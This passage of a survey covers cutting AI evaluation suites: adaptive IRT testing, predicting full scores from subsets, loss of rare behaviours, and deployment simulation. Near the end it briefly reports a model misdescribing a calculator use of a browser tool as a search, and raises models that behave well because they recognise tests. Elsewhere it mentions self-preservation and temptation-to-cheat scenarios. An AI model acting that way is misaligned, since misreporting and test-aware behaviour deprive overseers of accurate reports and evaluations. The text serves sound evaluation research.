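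Coverage can also neglect unusual cases. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) applies facility location to whole benchmarks, using past scores to measure similarity. Smola's example has three near-duplicate chemistry tests, two other tests, the average of those two, and one outlier unrelated to the rest. Facility location picks a chemistry test and then the average, because each represents others. A rule that picks the least predictable test would take the outlier second. Smola found that coverage predicts the missing scores better, so it is the right choice for estimating an average, but the outlier may be the case most worth keeping in a catalogue of failures.

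### Adaptive testing

All the methods so far use the same subset for every model. In *adaptive testing*, each result determines which case comes next, as in some computerised exams. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted IRT values to the results of 102 models and then tested each new model as follows:

1. Start with an initial guess of the model's ability.
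2. Run the case with the highest Fisher information at that ability.
3. Update the ability estimate.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out or the estimate is precise enough.

Suppose G's estimated ability starts at 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Case 2 has the highest information, at 0.79. G passes it, and the estimate rises to 0.32. Cases 4 and 5 are now the most informative. G fails case 4, which lowers the estimate to 0.14, and passes case 5, which raises it to 0.72. If a model failed case 2, its estimate would instead drop to −0.75, and it would get case 1 or 3 next, because testing it on the harder cases would add little information about its ability.

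Hofmann and colleagues tested this on training checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different stages of its training. They used six models and six benchmarks. They also tried random cases with IRT scoring, to separate the effect of the scoring from the effect of the selection. Lower numbers are better in this table:

| Measure | Cases | Random cases, pass rate | Random cases, IRT | Adaptive cases, IRT |
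|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted rank | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation between checkpoints | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

The first measure is how well a result on one benchmark predicts the ranking on another that tests the same ability. Most of the improvement on this measure came from IRT scoring, and the improvement was small by 500 cases. The reduction in fluctuation came mainly from choosing cases adaptively and was large at every test size. On MMLU, adaptive testing did better than random sampling on both measures with one-fiftieth as many cases.

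The number of cases can also vary. On HellaSwag, Hofmann and colleagues stopped testing a model once the standard error of its estimated ability was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. For one model, that took about 20 cases early in training and more than 80 midway through.

Adaptive testing also avoided questions with wrong answer keys. A set of 100 random MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive set. Strong models don't reliably do better than weak ones on a mislabelled question, so its discrimination is low and adaptive testing rarely selects it. Selecting for high discrimination can also drop good cases. G's three-case test never reached case 7 or 8, whose discrimination was low only because they tested something different from the other cases. An evaluator who needs those cases covered can require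 a minimum number from each group.

Saving cases this way makes results harder to compare. G and the model that failed case 2 would share only one case after two steps, so a paired test would have almost no data. Comparing their abilities instead depends on the IRT values being right. The evaluator also has to convert the ability into a pass rate if readers expect one, and record each model's sequence of cases so that others can reproduce the result.

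Choosing cases one at a time also makes the evaluation slower, as early stopping does. If each scenario takes ten minutes, 50 run in sequence take more than eight hours, while a fixed subset of 50 run in parallel takes about ten minutes. Ling and colleagues describe a compromise in which every model first runs the same small set of probe cases. The evaluator finds the source models whose results are most similar to the target's, uses them to choose one further batch for the target, and runs that batch in parallel.

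Adaptive testing needs the same data as other IRT methods and depends even more on the fitted values, since they determine both the selection and the score. It assumes that cases hard for the source models will be hard for the target. A target stronger than all the source models is a particular problem because it quickly reaches the cases they all failed. The fit gives all of these cases the same maximum difficulty, because nothing in the response matrix distinguishes a slightly harder case from an impossible one. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting regularly with results from newer models.

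## How well reduced suites reproduce scores and rankings

In 2024, Maia Polo and colleagues used 100 selected questions to estimate models' scores on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, with an average error of under 2 percentage points. One full run of HELM, a broad collection of benchmarks, took over 4,000 GPU hours or more than $10,000 in API fees, so small subsets became popular.

The right baseline is 100 questions picked at random. For a model that answers 70 percent correctly, a random sample of 100 has a standard error of 4.6 points, and the average absolute error is about 0.8 times that, or 3.7 points. The chosen questions cut this error nearly in half. A random sample would need about 330 questions to do as well, which is still only 2 percent of MMLU.

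An average error of 2 points also means some errors are much larger. If the errors follow a bell curve, one in 20 is bigger than about 4.9 points. With 100 random questions, one in 20 is bigger than 9 points.

### Choosing the cases or predicting from them

To find out whether such gains come from the choice of cases or from the prediction formula, Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with full results for at least 84 models. In each of 100 trials, they used a random three-quarters of the models as sources, ran each remaining model on 50 cases, and measured how far each method's estimate was from the full-suite score.

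The plain average of 50 random cases was off by 4.8 points. The best earlier method, gp-IRT from tinyBenchmarks, reduced this error by an average of 30 percent across the benchmarks. A much simpler method reduced it by 37 percent by drawing the 50 cases at random and predicting the full score with ridge regression fitted to the source models. Trying 10,000 random subsets and keeping the one that predicted best increased the reduction only to 42 percent. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the prediction formula accounts for most of the improvement and the choice of cases matters relatively little.

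Later results suggest that the choice can matter more when there are many source models. Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, picked the questions on which source models disagreed most, and predicted the full score from the probabilities that the target model gave to each possible answer. With 382 source models and 100 MMLU questions, they got these average errors:

| Questions | Prediction | Average error |
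|---|---|---|
| Random | Plain average | 3.45 points |
| Random | gp-IRT | 2.79 |
| Clustered by IRT values | gp-IRT | 3.25 |
| Clustered by past results | gp-IRT | 2.08 |
| Random | From answer probabilities | 1.81 |
| Most disagreement | From answer probabilities | 1.07 |

Better prediction nearly halved the error when questions were chosen at random, and choosing questions by disagreement then cut it by another 41 percent. But clustering questions by IRT values did worse than picking them at random. DISCO needs a lot of data. With 30 source models, it ranked models worse than a plain average over random questions, which uses no source models. Because DISCO needs a probability for each of several fixed answers, it doesn't work for essays, summaries or conversations without major changes.

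Zhang and colleagues also concluded that no method beats plain random sampling with twice as many cases, but their averages don't support this for the smallest subsets. Ridge regression on 50 random cases was off by 2.9 points, while the plain average of 100 was off by 3.3. Ridge regression on 100 cases and the plain average of 200 were both off by 2.1. Still, an evaluator without a large response matrix can get similar precision by running a few dozen more cases.

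### Models stronger than the sources

In those tests, the target models came from the same pool as the source models. Evaluators often want to test a model that is better than any before it. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues used the weakest half of the models as sources and the strongest 30 percent as targets. The average errors, in points, were:

| Method | Similar targets, 50 cases | Similar targets, 200 cases | Stronger targets, 50 cases | Stronger targets, 200 cases |
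|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cases, plain average | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random cases, prediction-corrected (AIPW) | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Random cases, ridge regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, ridge regression | 2.7 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 |

The two methods that did best on similar models had nearly three times the plain average's error on stronger models. Of the ten alternatives to the plain average, only AIPW still beat it overall, and it did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. Its advantage was small and had almost disappeared by 200 test cases.

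Going from 50 to 200 cases more than halved the error of the plain average but reduced the regression's error by only 2.5 points, from 13.6. Most of the regression's error is bias, because the formula pulls a strong model's estimate towards the scores of the weaker source models.

In an experiment on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, regression more than halved the error of random sampling when the source models covered the full range of accuracy. When all the source models scored below 80 percent, regression still did better than random sampling for target models in that range, but its estimates became much worse for targets above 80 percent.

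Targets can differ from the source models in which cases they pass, as well as in strength. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each target passed and failed the same cases as the sources, beyond what their scores alone would produce by chance. For almost every method except the plain average, including AIPW, errors tended to be larger for targets that resembled the sources less. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 cases was more accurate on average than plain sampling with 100, but less accurate for the most unusual models, whose results are harder to predict.

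Bowyer and colleagues repeated the test with their own method, which chooses cases by mRMR and predicts with kernel ridge regression. They used 30 source models and a tenth of the cases from each of seven benchmarks. They also tried two other splits. In one, the sources came from the bottom 70 percent of models, which left no gap between sources and targets. In the other, on six of the benchmarks, they held out a whole family of models, such as Qwen or Llama. The average errors were:

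| Target models | mRMR and kernel regression | gp-IRT | Plain random average | AIPW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the same pool as the sources | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| From a family missing from the sources | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Top 30%, with sources from the bottom 70% | 7.6 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Top 30%, with sources from the bottom 50% | 10.5 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 2.9 |

The best method's error barely changed when the targets came from a new model family, but it increased five to seven times when the targets were stronger. The method put about 8 percent of pairs in the wrong order when targets and sources came from the same pool, and about 24 percent in the hardest test, compared with 12 percent for plain random sampling. The replication used leaderboard results that Zhang and colleagues had processed, so it confirms the problem for a newer method but not on new data.

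### Is the test with stronger models realistic?

Rubinstein and colleagues object that splitting models by performance creates "an artificial stress test". They split 424 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard by date instead, because evaluators use old models to predict new ones. They used the models published before 13 January 2024 to predict the ranking of the newest tenth. The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.987 with the true one, compared with 0.986 for a random split.

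This is good evidence for an evaluator who tests ordinary new models against a large collection of old ones. But newer models aren't necessarily stronger than older ones. The leaderboard's models ranged from 1.3 to 72 billion parameters, and most of the newer ones probably scored within the range of the 382 older ones. If so, the split by date hardly tested the situation that worried Zhang and colleagues. Rubinstein and colleagues name changes in the population of models as DISCO's main limitation, and suggest retraining the predictor on newer models.

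Zhang and colleagues' split is harsher than what most developers face. It leaves out the fifth of models that rank between the sources and the targets, while a developer with a new flagship model usually has results for the previous one, which may be only a few points weaker. This gap doesn't fully explain the error, because regression was still off by 7.6 points in the 70 percent split, which has no gap. But every target in that split was also stronger than every source, and some were much stronger. For a model slightly above the strongest source, the error would probably be between 1.5 and 7.6 points.

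The possible losses are unequal, though. In Bowyer and colleagues' tests, AIPW's error is 0.8 accuracy points higher than their method's when the target model resembles the source models, but 4.7 points lower when the target comes from the top 30 percent of models and the sources from the rest. AIPW therefore has the lower expected error if the chance of such a mismatch is more than about 15 percent. A developer comparing training checkpoints of a familiar kind of model can reasonably use regression. For a model that may set a new record, a random sample is safer, with or without the AIPW correction.

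### How far apart two models must be

A small average error doesn't guarantee that a subset puts two models in the right order. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) tested subsets of 10 to 1,000 cases. They grouped all pairs of target models by the gap between their full-benchmark scores, in half-point steps, and calculated how often the subset agreed with the full benchmark about which model was better. Their *minimum detectable ability difference* (MDAD) is the smallest gap at which the two agree at least 80 percent of the time.

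Ordering two models correctly 80 percent of the time, when guessing would be right half the time, requires a true gap of only 0.84 standard errors. The minimum detectable difference used for planning comparisons is much stricter, at 2.80 standard errors. If a random subset has an MDAD of 2 points, the true gap would therefore need to be nearly 7 points to produce a significant result 80 percent of the time.

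Even by this standard, very small subsets did badly. Yauney and colleagues used results from 366 models on MMLU and 470 on three other benchmarks, with up to 300 of them as sources. With ten cases, no method could reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 points on MMLU-Pro, 6 points on BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) or 6.5 points on GPQA. Anchor Points did much better than the other methods at this size. On MMLU, the MDAD was 12.5 points for ten cases chosen by the tinyBenchmarks method and 20 points for ten random cases.

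On MMLU-Pro, no ten-case subset correctly ordered models 2 points apart more than 65 percent of the time. With 500 cases, many selection methods, including random sampling, did so more than 90 percent of the time. Telling close models apart often took 250 cases or more. By 250 cases, random sampling was competitive with the other methods on the three larger benchmarks. On GPQA, which has only 448 questions, it was competitive at 200.

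Anchor Points ranked models well with few cases, although its weighted average gave some of the worst score estimates in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. Both can be true because misestimating two models' scores by the same amount doesn't change their order. On MMLU-Pro with 100 cases, Anchor Points had a larger average error than random sampling but a lower MDAD.

The clustering method lost its advantage in large subsets. When it selected 1,000 cases from MMLU-Pro, 47 percent of its clusters contained a single question, while the largest tenth contained half of the benchmark. A hundred of the selected questions therefore represented thousands of others, and the remaining 900 added little.

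Evaluators usually compare fairly similar models, which are harder to rank with a reduced suite. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, most of which scored between 27 and 40 percent on MMLU-Pro. With 25 cases, every method had an MDAD of at least 5 points, and 51 percent of the pairs were no more than 5 points apart. An evaluator couldn't rely on the subset to rank any of those pairs, though it would rank some of them correctly. With 1,000 cases, most methods had an MDAD of 2 points, and 21 percent of the pairs were still too close to rank reliably.

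### What a high rank correlation can hide

Most papers on reduced suites summarise how well the rankings agree with a single correlation. *Kendall's τ* is 1 minus twice the share of model pairs that the subset puts in the wrong order. *Spearman's ρ* is the ordinary correlation between the models' true and estimated ranks. Both equal 1 when the rankings are identical and average about 0 when the estimated ranking is random.

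Both measures can be high even when a subset gets only the easy comparisons right. Suppose there are 40 models in ten groups of four. The groups are 5 points apart, and the models within each group are nearly tied. A subset orders the groups correctly but orders the models within each group at random. Only 60 of the 780 pairs are within a group, and the subset gets about 30 of them wrong. Kendall's τ is then about 0.92 and Spearman's ρ about 0.99. This ρ is as high as DISCO's correlation of 0.987, measured on about 40 models. DISCO may well order close pairs better than chance, but the correlation can't show whether it does.

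The correlation also depends on which models are compared. With ten cases chosen by Anchor Points, Yauney and colleagues found a Kendall's τ of 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.43 on GPQA, though the MDAD was about 6 points on both. Scores on BIG-Bench Hard ranged from 25 to 75 percent, so many pairs of models were far apart, while scores on GPQA ranged only from 21 to 45 percent. Adding a few very weak models could raise the correlation on either benchmark without making the subset any better.

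For the same reason, a subset can identify the best model but put mid-ranked models in the wrong order. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, the top model led two-thirds of the others by more than 5 points, while a model in the middle was that far from only a third. A developer choosing the best model may therefore need fewer test cases than one checking whether a mid-ranked model improved.

### Skipping whole benchmarks

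An evaluator can also leave out an entire benchmark and predict its score from the model's scores on others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23 percent of the combinations had a score. Their method, BenchPress, fills in the rest:

1. Convert each percentage score s to log(s/(100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100.
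2. Rescale every benchmark to the same average and spread.
3. Predict each missing score as the overall average, plus an adjustment for how strong the model is, plus an adjustment for the benchmark, plus a correction.
4. Convert the prediction back to the original scale.

The correction gives each model two numbers and each benchmark two weights, multiplies each number by its matching weight and adds the products. Across the completed table, the strongest pattern was general capability. The second strongest separated coding and long-document benchmarks from those on competition mathematics and web research. Using more than two numbers per model made predictions of hidden scores worse.

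Zeng and Papailiopoulos also report that two factors explain over 90 percent of the variation in gap-free parts of the table. This is weaker evidence because those parts are small. One covers 13 benchmarks but only six models, and a few factors will always explain most of the differences among six models.

When half of each model's scores were hidden, the predictions had a median error of 4.6 points, with a long tail of much larger errors. Running 45 random questions from a benchmark on which a model scores 70 percent gives about the same median error. For a quick multiple-choice test, running the 45 questions is easier than predicting the score and avoids the risk of a large error on an unusual model. Prediction is more attractive when a single task takes hours.

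GPT-5.5 predicted the same hidden scores with a median error of 3.5 points when its prompt named the model and benchmark and included the scores of five similar models. Without the names, the error rose to 4.7 points, so part of its accuracy probably came from memorized published results.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos's main result is a median error of 3.9 points when predicting scores from only five benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, the programming-contest rating Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1. This figure is too optimistic because they chose the five on the same table they used to measure the error, and because they counted the five known scores as predictions with zero error. They acknowledge both problems and recommend repeating the selection whenever the table changes.

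Counting known scores as perfect matters even more in their test on new releases. They predicted the scores of 27 models using only models released earlier and a few of the new model's own scores. The median error, with known scores counted as zero error, was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. If a model has 30 scores and ten are known, the median of all 30 errors is only about the 25th percentile of the errors on the 20 real predictions, so roughly three-quarters of those predictions would be off by more than 2.6 points. With five known scores, about 60 percent would be off by more than 4.8 points.

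Predicted rankings are usually less reliable when models have similar scores. When two models were at least 5 points apart on a benchmark, BenchPress put them in the right order 92 percent of the time. Including closer pairs lowered this to 84 percent. Since the closer pairs were less than a quarter of the total, BenchPress probably did little better than chance on them.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested what makes a score hard to predict. Errors were larger for benchmarks whose scores varied widely between models, that few models had been tested on, or that no other benchmark closely tracked. Removing all other benchmarks on the same topic made no detectable difference, so predicting a coding score may not require scores from other coding tests. Errors were also larger for models with few known scores or no close match in the table, and when the table contained only much older models. Weaker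 models were harder to predict than stronger ones. This is consistent with the finding about targets stronger than their sources, because most of the strong models here had similar models in the table.

The error for the hardest model to predict was about 40 times the error for the easiest, so the average error is a poor guide to the error for any one model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore trained a second predictor to estimate the error of each prediction from the factors above and from how much several prediction methods disagreed. For the fifth of predictions with the lowest estimated error, the median error was 1.8 points. An evaluator could skip the benchmarks with low estimated error and run the ones with uncertain predictions.

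The data also limit the accuracy of any such prediction. The scores come from developers and third parties who used different prompts and settings, and different testing software alone can change a score by more than 5 points. BenchPress predicts the score someone would probably publish, which may differ from the one the evaluator would measure. Most of the scores are for mathematics, coding, tool use and knowledge. A column labelled "Safety" was among the five benchmarks with the weakest connection to general capability, so high scores on other benchmarks are a poor reason to skip a safety test.

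Even when an evaluator has earlier models' individual answers instead of published totals, those models may have answered different questions from the same benchmark, as they do after adaptive testing. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) calls such data "unpaired" and studies how to predict scores from it, including scores on tasks the target model has never run. The regression methods that did best on similar models can't use such data directly, because they need every source model's result on every kept case.

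## Which behaviours are lost when a suite is cut

A cut that preserves a model's score can still remove every scenario that triggers a particular behaviour. The risk depends mainly on how many scenarios trigger that behaviour.

Suppose an evaluator keeps a random 100 of 1,000 scenarios. A behaviour that only one scenario triggers has a 10 percent chance of surviving the cut. If five scenarios trigger it, the sample misses all five with probability 900/1,000 × 899/999 × 898/998 × 897/997 × 896/996, or about 59 percent, so the behaviour survives 41 percent of the time. With 20 triggering scenarios, it survives 88 percent of the time, and it needs about 28 for a 95 percent chance.

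In general, if k of the N scenarios trigger a behaviour and the evaluator keeps n of them, its chance of survival is:

1 − C(N − k, n)/C(N, n) ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the share of possible samples that avoid all k triggering scenarios. Adding up the chance that each kind of behaviour is kept gives the expected number of kinds kept. The sum is correct even if some scenarios trigger several behaviours.

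In an invented example, a model fails in 165 of 1,000 scenarios, with 40 kinds of failure. Twenty kinds occur in one scenario each, ten kinds in two scenarios each, five kinds in five scenarios each, and five kinds in twenty scenarios each.

| Scenarios kept | Kinds of failure kept, on average | Standard error of the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3.5 points |
| 250 | 18 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 27 | 1.2 |
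| 900 | 38 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 0 |

With half of the scenarios, the evaluator knows the suite's failure rate almost exactly but has lost a third of the kinds of failure.

Even these figures are optimistic, because a scenario that can trigger a behaviour may not do so every time it runs. If five scenarios can trigger a behaviour, but each does so in only half of its runs, a random 100 scenarios run once each have about a 23 percent chance of showing it, rather than 41 percent.

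An evaluator with the full results could instead pick one scenario for each of the 40 kinds of failure, but those 40 scenarios would cover only the kinds that earlier models have already shown.

### What the full suite has missed

The full suite has blind spots too, and its results give a hint of how large they are. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method for estimating the probability of things nobody has seen yet. It came out of work with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025). If f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once in n observations, the *Good–Turing estimate* is:

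probability that the next observation is a new kind ≈ f₁/n

To see why this works, take a kind of failure that occurs with probability p. The chance that it appears exactly once in n observations is np(1 − p)^(n − 1). Dividing by n leaves p(1 − p)^(n − 1), which is the chance that the first n − 1 observations miss it and the next one shows it. Summing over all kinds shows that the expected number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by n, equals the chance that the last observation is a new kind. *Forking* (2026) points out that the ratio therefore describes a sample of n − 1 observations, which makes little difference when n is large.

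In the invented suite, 20 kinds of failure appeared exactly once in 1,000 scenarios, so another 100 scenarios from the same source would reveal an estimated two new kinds, a rate of 2 percent. Dividing the 20 by the 165 failures instead gives an estimate that about 12 percent of further failures would be of a new kind. The count of 20 could easily have been 11 or 29 by chance, so the 2 percent could be anywhere from about 1 to 3 percent.

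A *discovery curve* shows this graphically. It plots the number of kinds found against the number of scenarios run, averaged over many random orders. The table above gives five points on such a curve. The first 100 scenarios reveal ten kinds and the last 100 only two, and the slope at the end matches the Good–Turing estimate. An evaluator with only a reduced suite can also use this estimate. In a random 100 of these scenarios, about seven of the ten kinds found would appear only once, which gives an estimate of 7 percent, a clear sign that the subset is incomplete.

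The estimate gives the probability of seeing something new, but not the number of kinds still unseen. A 2 percent chance might cover 20 undiscovered kinds of failure or 2,000 much rarer ones. Anne Chao's 1984 estimator, cited in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024), gives a rough minimum of f₁²/(2f₂) undiscovered kinds, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of kinds seen exactly once and exactly twice. Here that is 20²/(2 × 10), or 20 more kinds.

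The estimate assumes that the observations are independent draws from one source. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* tested it on sequences of words in a million words of text and found errors, probably because language is "clumpy", meaning that a phrase that appears once in a document is likely to appear again. Paraphrased scenarios have the same problem. If each scenario comes in ten versions, a failure that one scenario triggers may appear ten times, so almost nothing appears exactly once and the estimate falls to nearly zero. The evaluator should therefore count families of scenarios rather than versions. Discarding scenarios that seem redundant, as Petri's developers did, raises the estimate because it removes repeats and makes one-off failures look more common.

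The result also depends on how finely the evaluator divides failures into kinds. If every failure counts as its own kind, the estimate will be that all future failures are new. Most importantly, the estimate applies only to further scenarios from the same source, so a flat discovery curve provides no information about situations that the suite's authors never considered.

### Diagnosing a model's weaknesses

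Developers also use test results to decide what to fix, so they need to know which areas a model is worst at. A subset that gives the right overall score may not show those areas. *Beyond Scores and Rankings* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Huawei, measured how often this happens. It used eight multilingual benchmarks of 571 to 39,105 cases each, with results from 40 to 42 models per benchmark. A tagging model sorted the cases into 35 groups by the capability they test. About 70 percent of the models served as sources, and the researchers ran the others on 1, 5 or 10 percent of each benchmark.

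They call the preservation of a model's strengths and weaknesses *diagnostic fidelity*, and measure it in two ways. *Profile alignment* is the rank correlation, within one model, between the group scores on the full benchmark and the group scores estimated from the subset. *Weakness recovery* is the share of the model's three lowest-scoring groups that are also in the bottom three according to the subset. These were the averages with 10 percent of the cases:

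| Method | Error in overall score | Correlation of model rankings | Profile alignment | Weakest three groups found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cases | 1.3 points | 0.94 | 0.49 | 41% |
| Random cases within each group | 1.6 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 57% |
| Anchor Points | 1.9 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 63% |
| tinyBenchmarks (clustered by past results) | 1.3 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 63% |
| DiagAnchor | 1.7 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 72% |

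A random subset gets a model's overall score almost exactly right but misses more than half of its main weaknesses. This is better than guessing three groups blindly, which would find about 10 percent of the weakest ones. Even tinyBenchmarks, the best method for ranking models, misses about one weak group in three.

Cutting a suite loses behaviours mainly because each group is left with very few cases. A tenth of the smallest benchmark is 57 cases for 16 groups, or between three and four per group on average, and a random draw leaves some groups with none. Drawing from every group helps, but a group score based on four cases is still mostly noise. Methods that use source models can predict the missing results, as long as the new model's weaknesses follow patterns seen in those models.

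DiagAnchor, which Liu and colleagues designed for this purpose, does both. It gives every group at least one case and divides the rest in proportion to the square root of group size, so small groups get more than their proportional share. Within each group, it picks representative cases by clustering past results, much as Anchor Points does. It then predicts the target's other results from the source models whose results best match the target's, and corrects each prediction by the error on the most similar case the target was run on. Dividing the cases equally between groups worked even better and found 75 percent of the weakest groups. With only 1 percent of the cases, DiagAnchor found 60 percent of them, slightly less than Anchor Points.

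The 41 percent figure for random sampling may overstate the practical harm. If a model's third- and fourth-weakest groups are half a point apart on the full benchmark, swapping them counts as a miss, though the difference would hardly matter to a developer. Some groups are so small that their full-benchmark scores are unreliable too, and the tagger put about one case in eight in the wrong group. DiagAnchor kept its lead when the ten newest models were the targets, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether it works for very different model families.

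Alignment suites are probably more vulnerable, because they divide fewer scenarios among more behaviours. Keeping a tenth of Petrova and Burden's 904 scenarios would leave two or three for each of their 37 behaviours. Petrova and Burden also found that models that do well on one behaviour tend to do well on the others, so the overall score should be fairly easy to predict from a subset. Self-preservation was the exception, as models that scored higher on it tended to score lower on alignment in general. A selection method that keeps the scenarios on which models with higher overall scores do better would therefore tend to drop the self-preservation scenarios.

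### The precedent from software testing

Software engineers ran into the same problem in the 1990s. They rerun a program's tests after every change, and large test suites can take weeks to run. *Test-suite minimisation* removes tests that run only code that the remaining tests also run. The minimised suite therefore has the same coverage as the original, where "coverage" means the share of the code that the tests run.

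Wong, Horgan and colleagues (1998), in *Effect of test set minimization on fault detection effectiveness*, found little or no loss in the ability to detect faults when they minimized test sets. But Rothermel, Harrold and colleagues (1998), in *An Empirical Study of the Effects of Minimization*, found that more than half of their 1,000 test suites lost over 50 percent of their ability to detect faults, and some lost all of it.

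Both teams planted faults in C programs and counted how many the tests caught before and after the cut, but the faults and the suites differed. Every fault in Rothermel's experiments could be detected by fewer than a quarter of the tests, compared with 41 percent of the faults in Wong's. Wong's collections also contained a few powerful tests that caught nearly everything, and many of Wong's suites had little redundancy, so minimisation removed few tests. The two results are much less contradictory under the survival formula, because a fault that three-quarters of the tests detect will still be caught after almost any cut, while a fault that only two tests detect will often be missed.

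Later experiments also had conflicting results. In *Test-Suite Reduction for Model Based Tests*, Heimdahl and George planted 100 faults in the specification of an aircraft guidance system and found that reduced suites caught significantly fewer of them, even though coverage stayed the same. In *An Empirical Study of JUnit Test-Suite Reduction*, however, Zhang, Marinov and colleagues cut the real test suites of four Java programs without substantial losses.

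The most realistic evidence comes from Shi, Gyori and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Test-Suite Reduction in Real Software Evolution*. They took 1,478 occasions on which real changes to 32 projects had made tests fail, rather than planting faults, and checked what a suite reduced earlier would have caught. It would have missed at least one fault on up to 52.2 percent of those occasions. That figure is pessimistic because it assumes that every failing test pointed to a separate fault. In one example, nine tests failed and the reduced suite contained only one of them, but all nine failures had the same cause and a one-line change fixed them.

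Neither the size of a cut nor the coverage lost was a good predictor of how many faults the reduced suite would miss. The number of faults it would have missed in the past was a better predictor, but still an unreliable one. About 20 percent of the tests would have been enough to catch every fault, but developers had no reliable way to tell in advance which ones.

The percentages don't carry over to AI models, but the loss still depends on how many tests detect each fault. In some ways, cutting a suite safely is harder for models. A minimised software suite runs the same code as the full one, but nearly every scenario runs the same neural network, so evaluators have no comparable measure of which parts a scenario tests and have to rely on topics, labels or past results. Further training can also change a model's behaviour anywhere, whereas a software change affects particular lines of code,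 so two scenarios that gave identical results for every earlier model may give different results for the next one. Because a model may fail in only some runs, a scenario that looks redundant can still provide another chance to see a failure.

### From the full suite to real use

Even a perfect reduction reproduces only the full suite's results, and most alignment suites are poor samples of real use. Their authors write scenarios to provoke failures, so temptations and conflicts appear far more often than in ordinary conversations. Human raters gave 100 of Petrova and Burden's scenarios an average plausibility of 3.86 out of 5, a moderate score that Petrova and Burden attribute to scenarios deliberately written to attack the model.

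One remedy for this mismatch is to reweight the results, as in post-stratification, but by each type's share of real use instead of its share of the suite:

| Type of scenario | Scenarios | Failure rate | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 100 | 1% | 98% |
| Request under time pressure | 100 | 10% | 1.9% |
| Strong temptation to cheat | 100 | 40% | 0.1% |

In this invented suite, the unweighted failure rate is 17 percent. The weighted rate is 0.98 × 1 + 0.019 × 10 + 0.001 × 40, or about 1.2 percent. It depends almost entirely on the single failure in 100 ordinary requests. The Wilson interval for the failure rate on ordinary requests runs from 0.2 to 5.4 percent, so the weighted rate could be from about 0.4 to 5.6 percent. The 200 difficult scenarios add almost nothing to its precision. By the rough formula for effective sample size, the 300 scenarios are equivalent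 to about 104 equally weighted ones.

Reweighting also can't correct for situations that the suite leaves out, or for scenarios that don't resemble real conversations of the same type. If a model recognises the invented temptations as tests and behaves well, giving them the right weight won't show how it behaves in real conversations.

Using real conversations avoids much of this. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method called *deployment simulation*. The developers take recent conversations, remove the old model's response, and have the new model write a replacement. They search the new responses for unfamiliar failures and count the familiar ones to forecast how often they will occur after release. After release, they make the same measurements on real traffic and compare them with the forecast. The evaluation covered about 1.3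 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026.

The forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, gmagazine reports. If a behaviour's true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. The largest errors were around a factor of ten. Across all behaviours, the simulation had mixed results compared with assuming that the new model would fail as often as the old one. It did clearly better where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The conversations also contained one new kind of failure, in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. An automated audit would have caught this before release.

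According to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), GPT-5.2 also judged only 5.1 percent of simulated conversations to be evaluations, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and almost 100 percent for traditional tests such as SWE-bench.

The method has several limits. The sample excludes conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. The earlier part of each conversation comes from an older model, so the test may not show how a long conversation would develop with the new one. Agents are harder to test because developers have to simulate the tools and files the agent would have used. People may also use a more capable model in ways that don't appear in last month's conversations. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world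 usage* that some failures appear only across the full range of real use, and describes a way to find them from users' responses.

Companies also rarely share private conversations with outside evaluators. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether public conversations could replace them. Public collections have their own bias, since people who let others publish their chats may use a model differently from people who don't.

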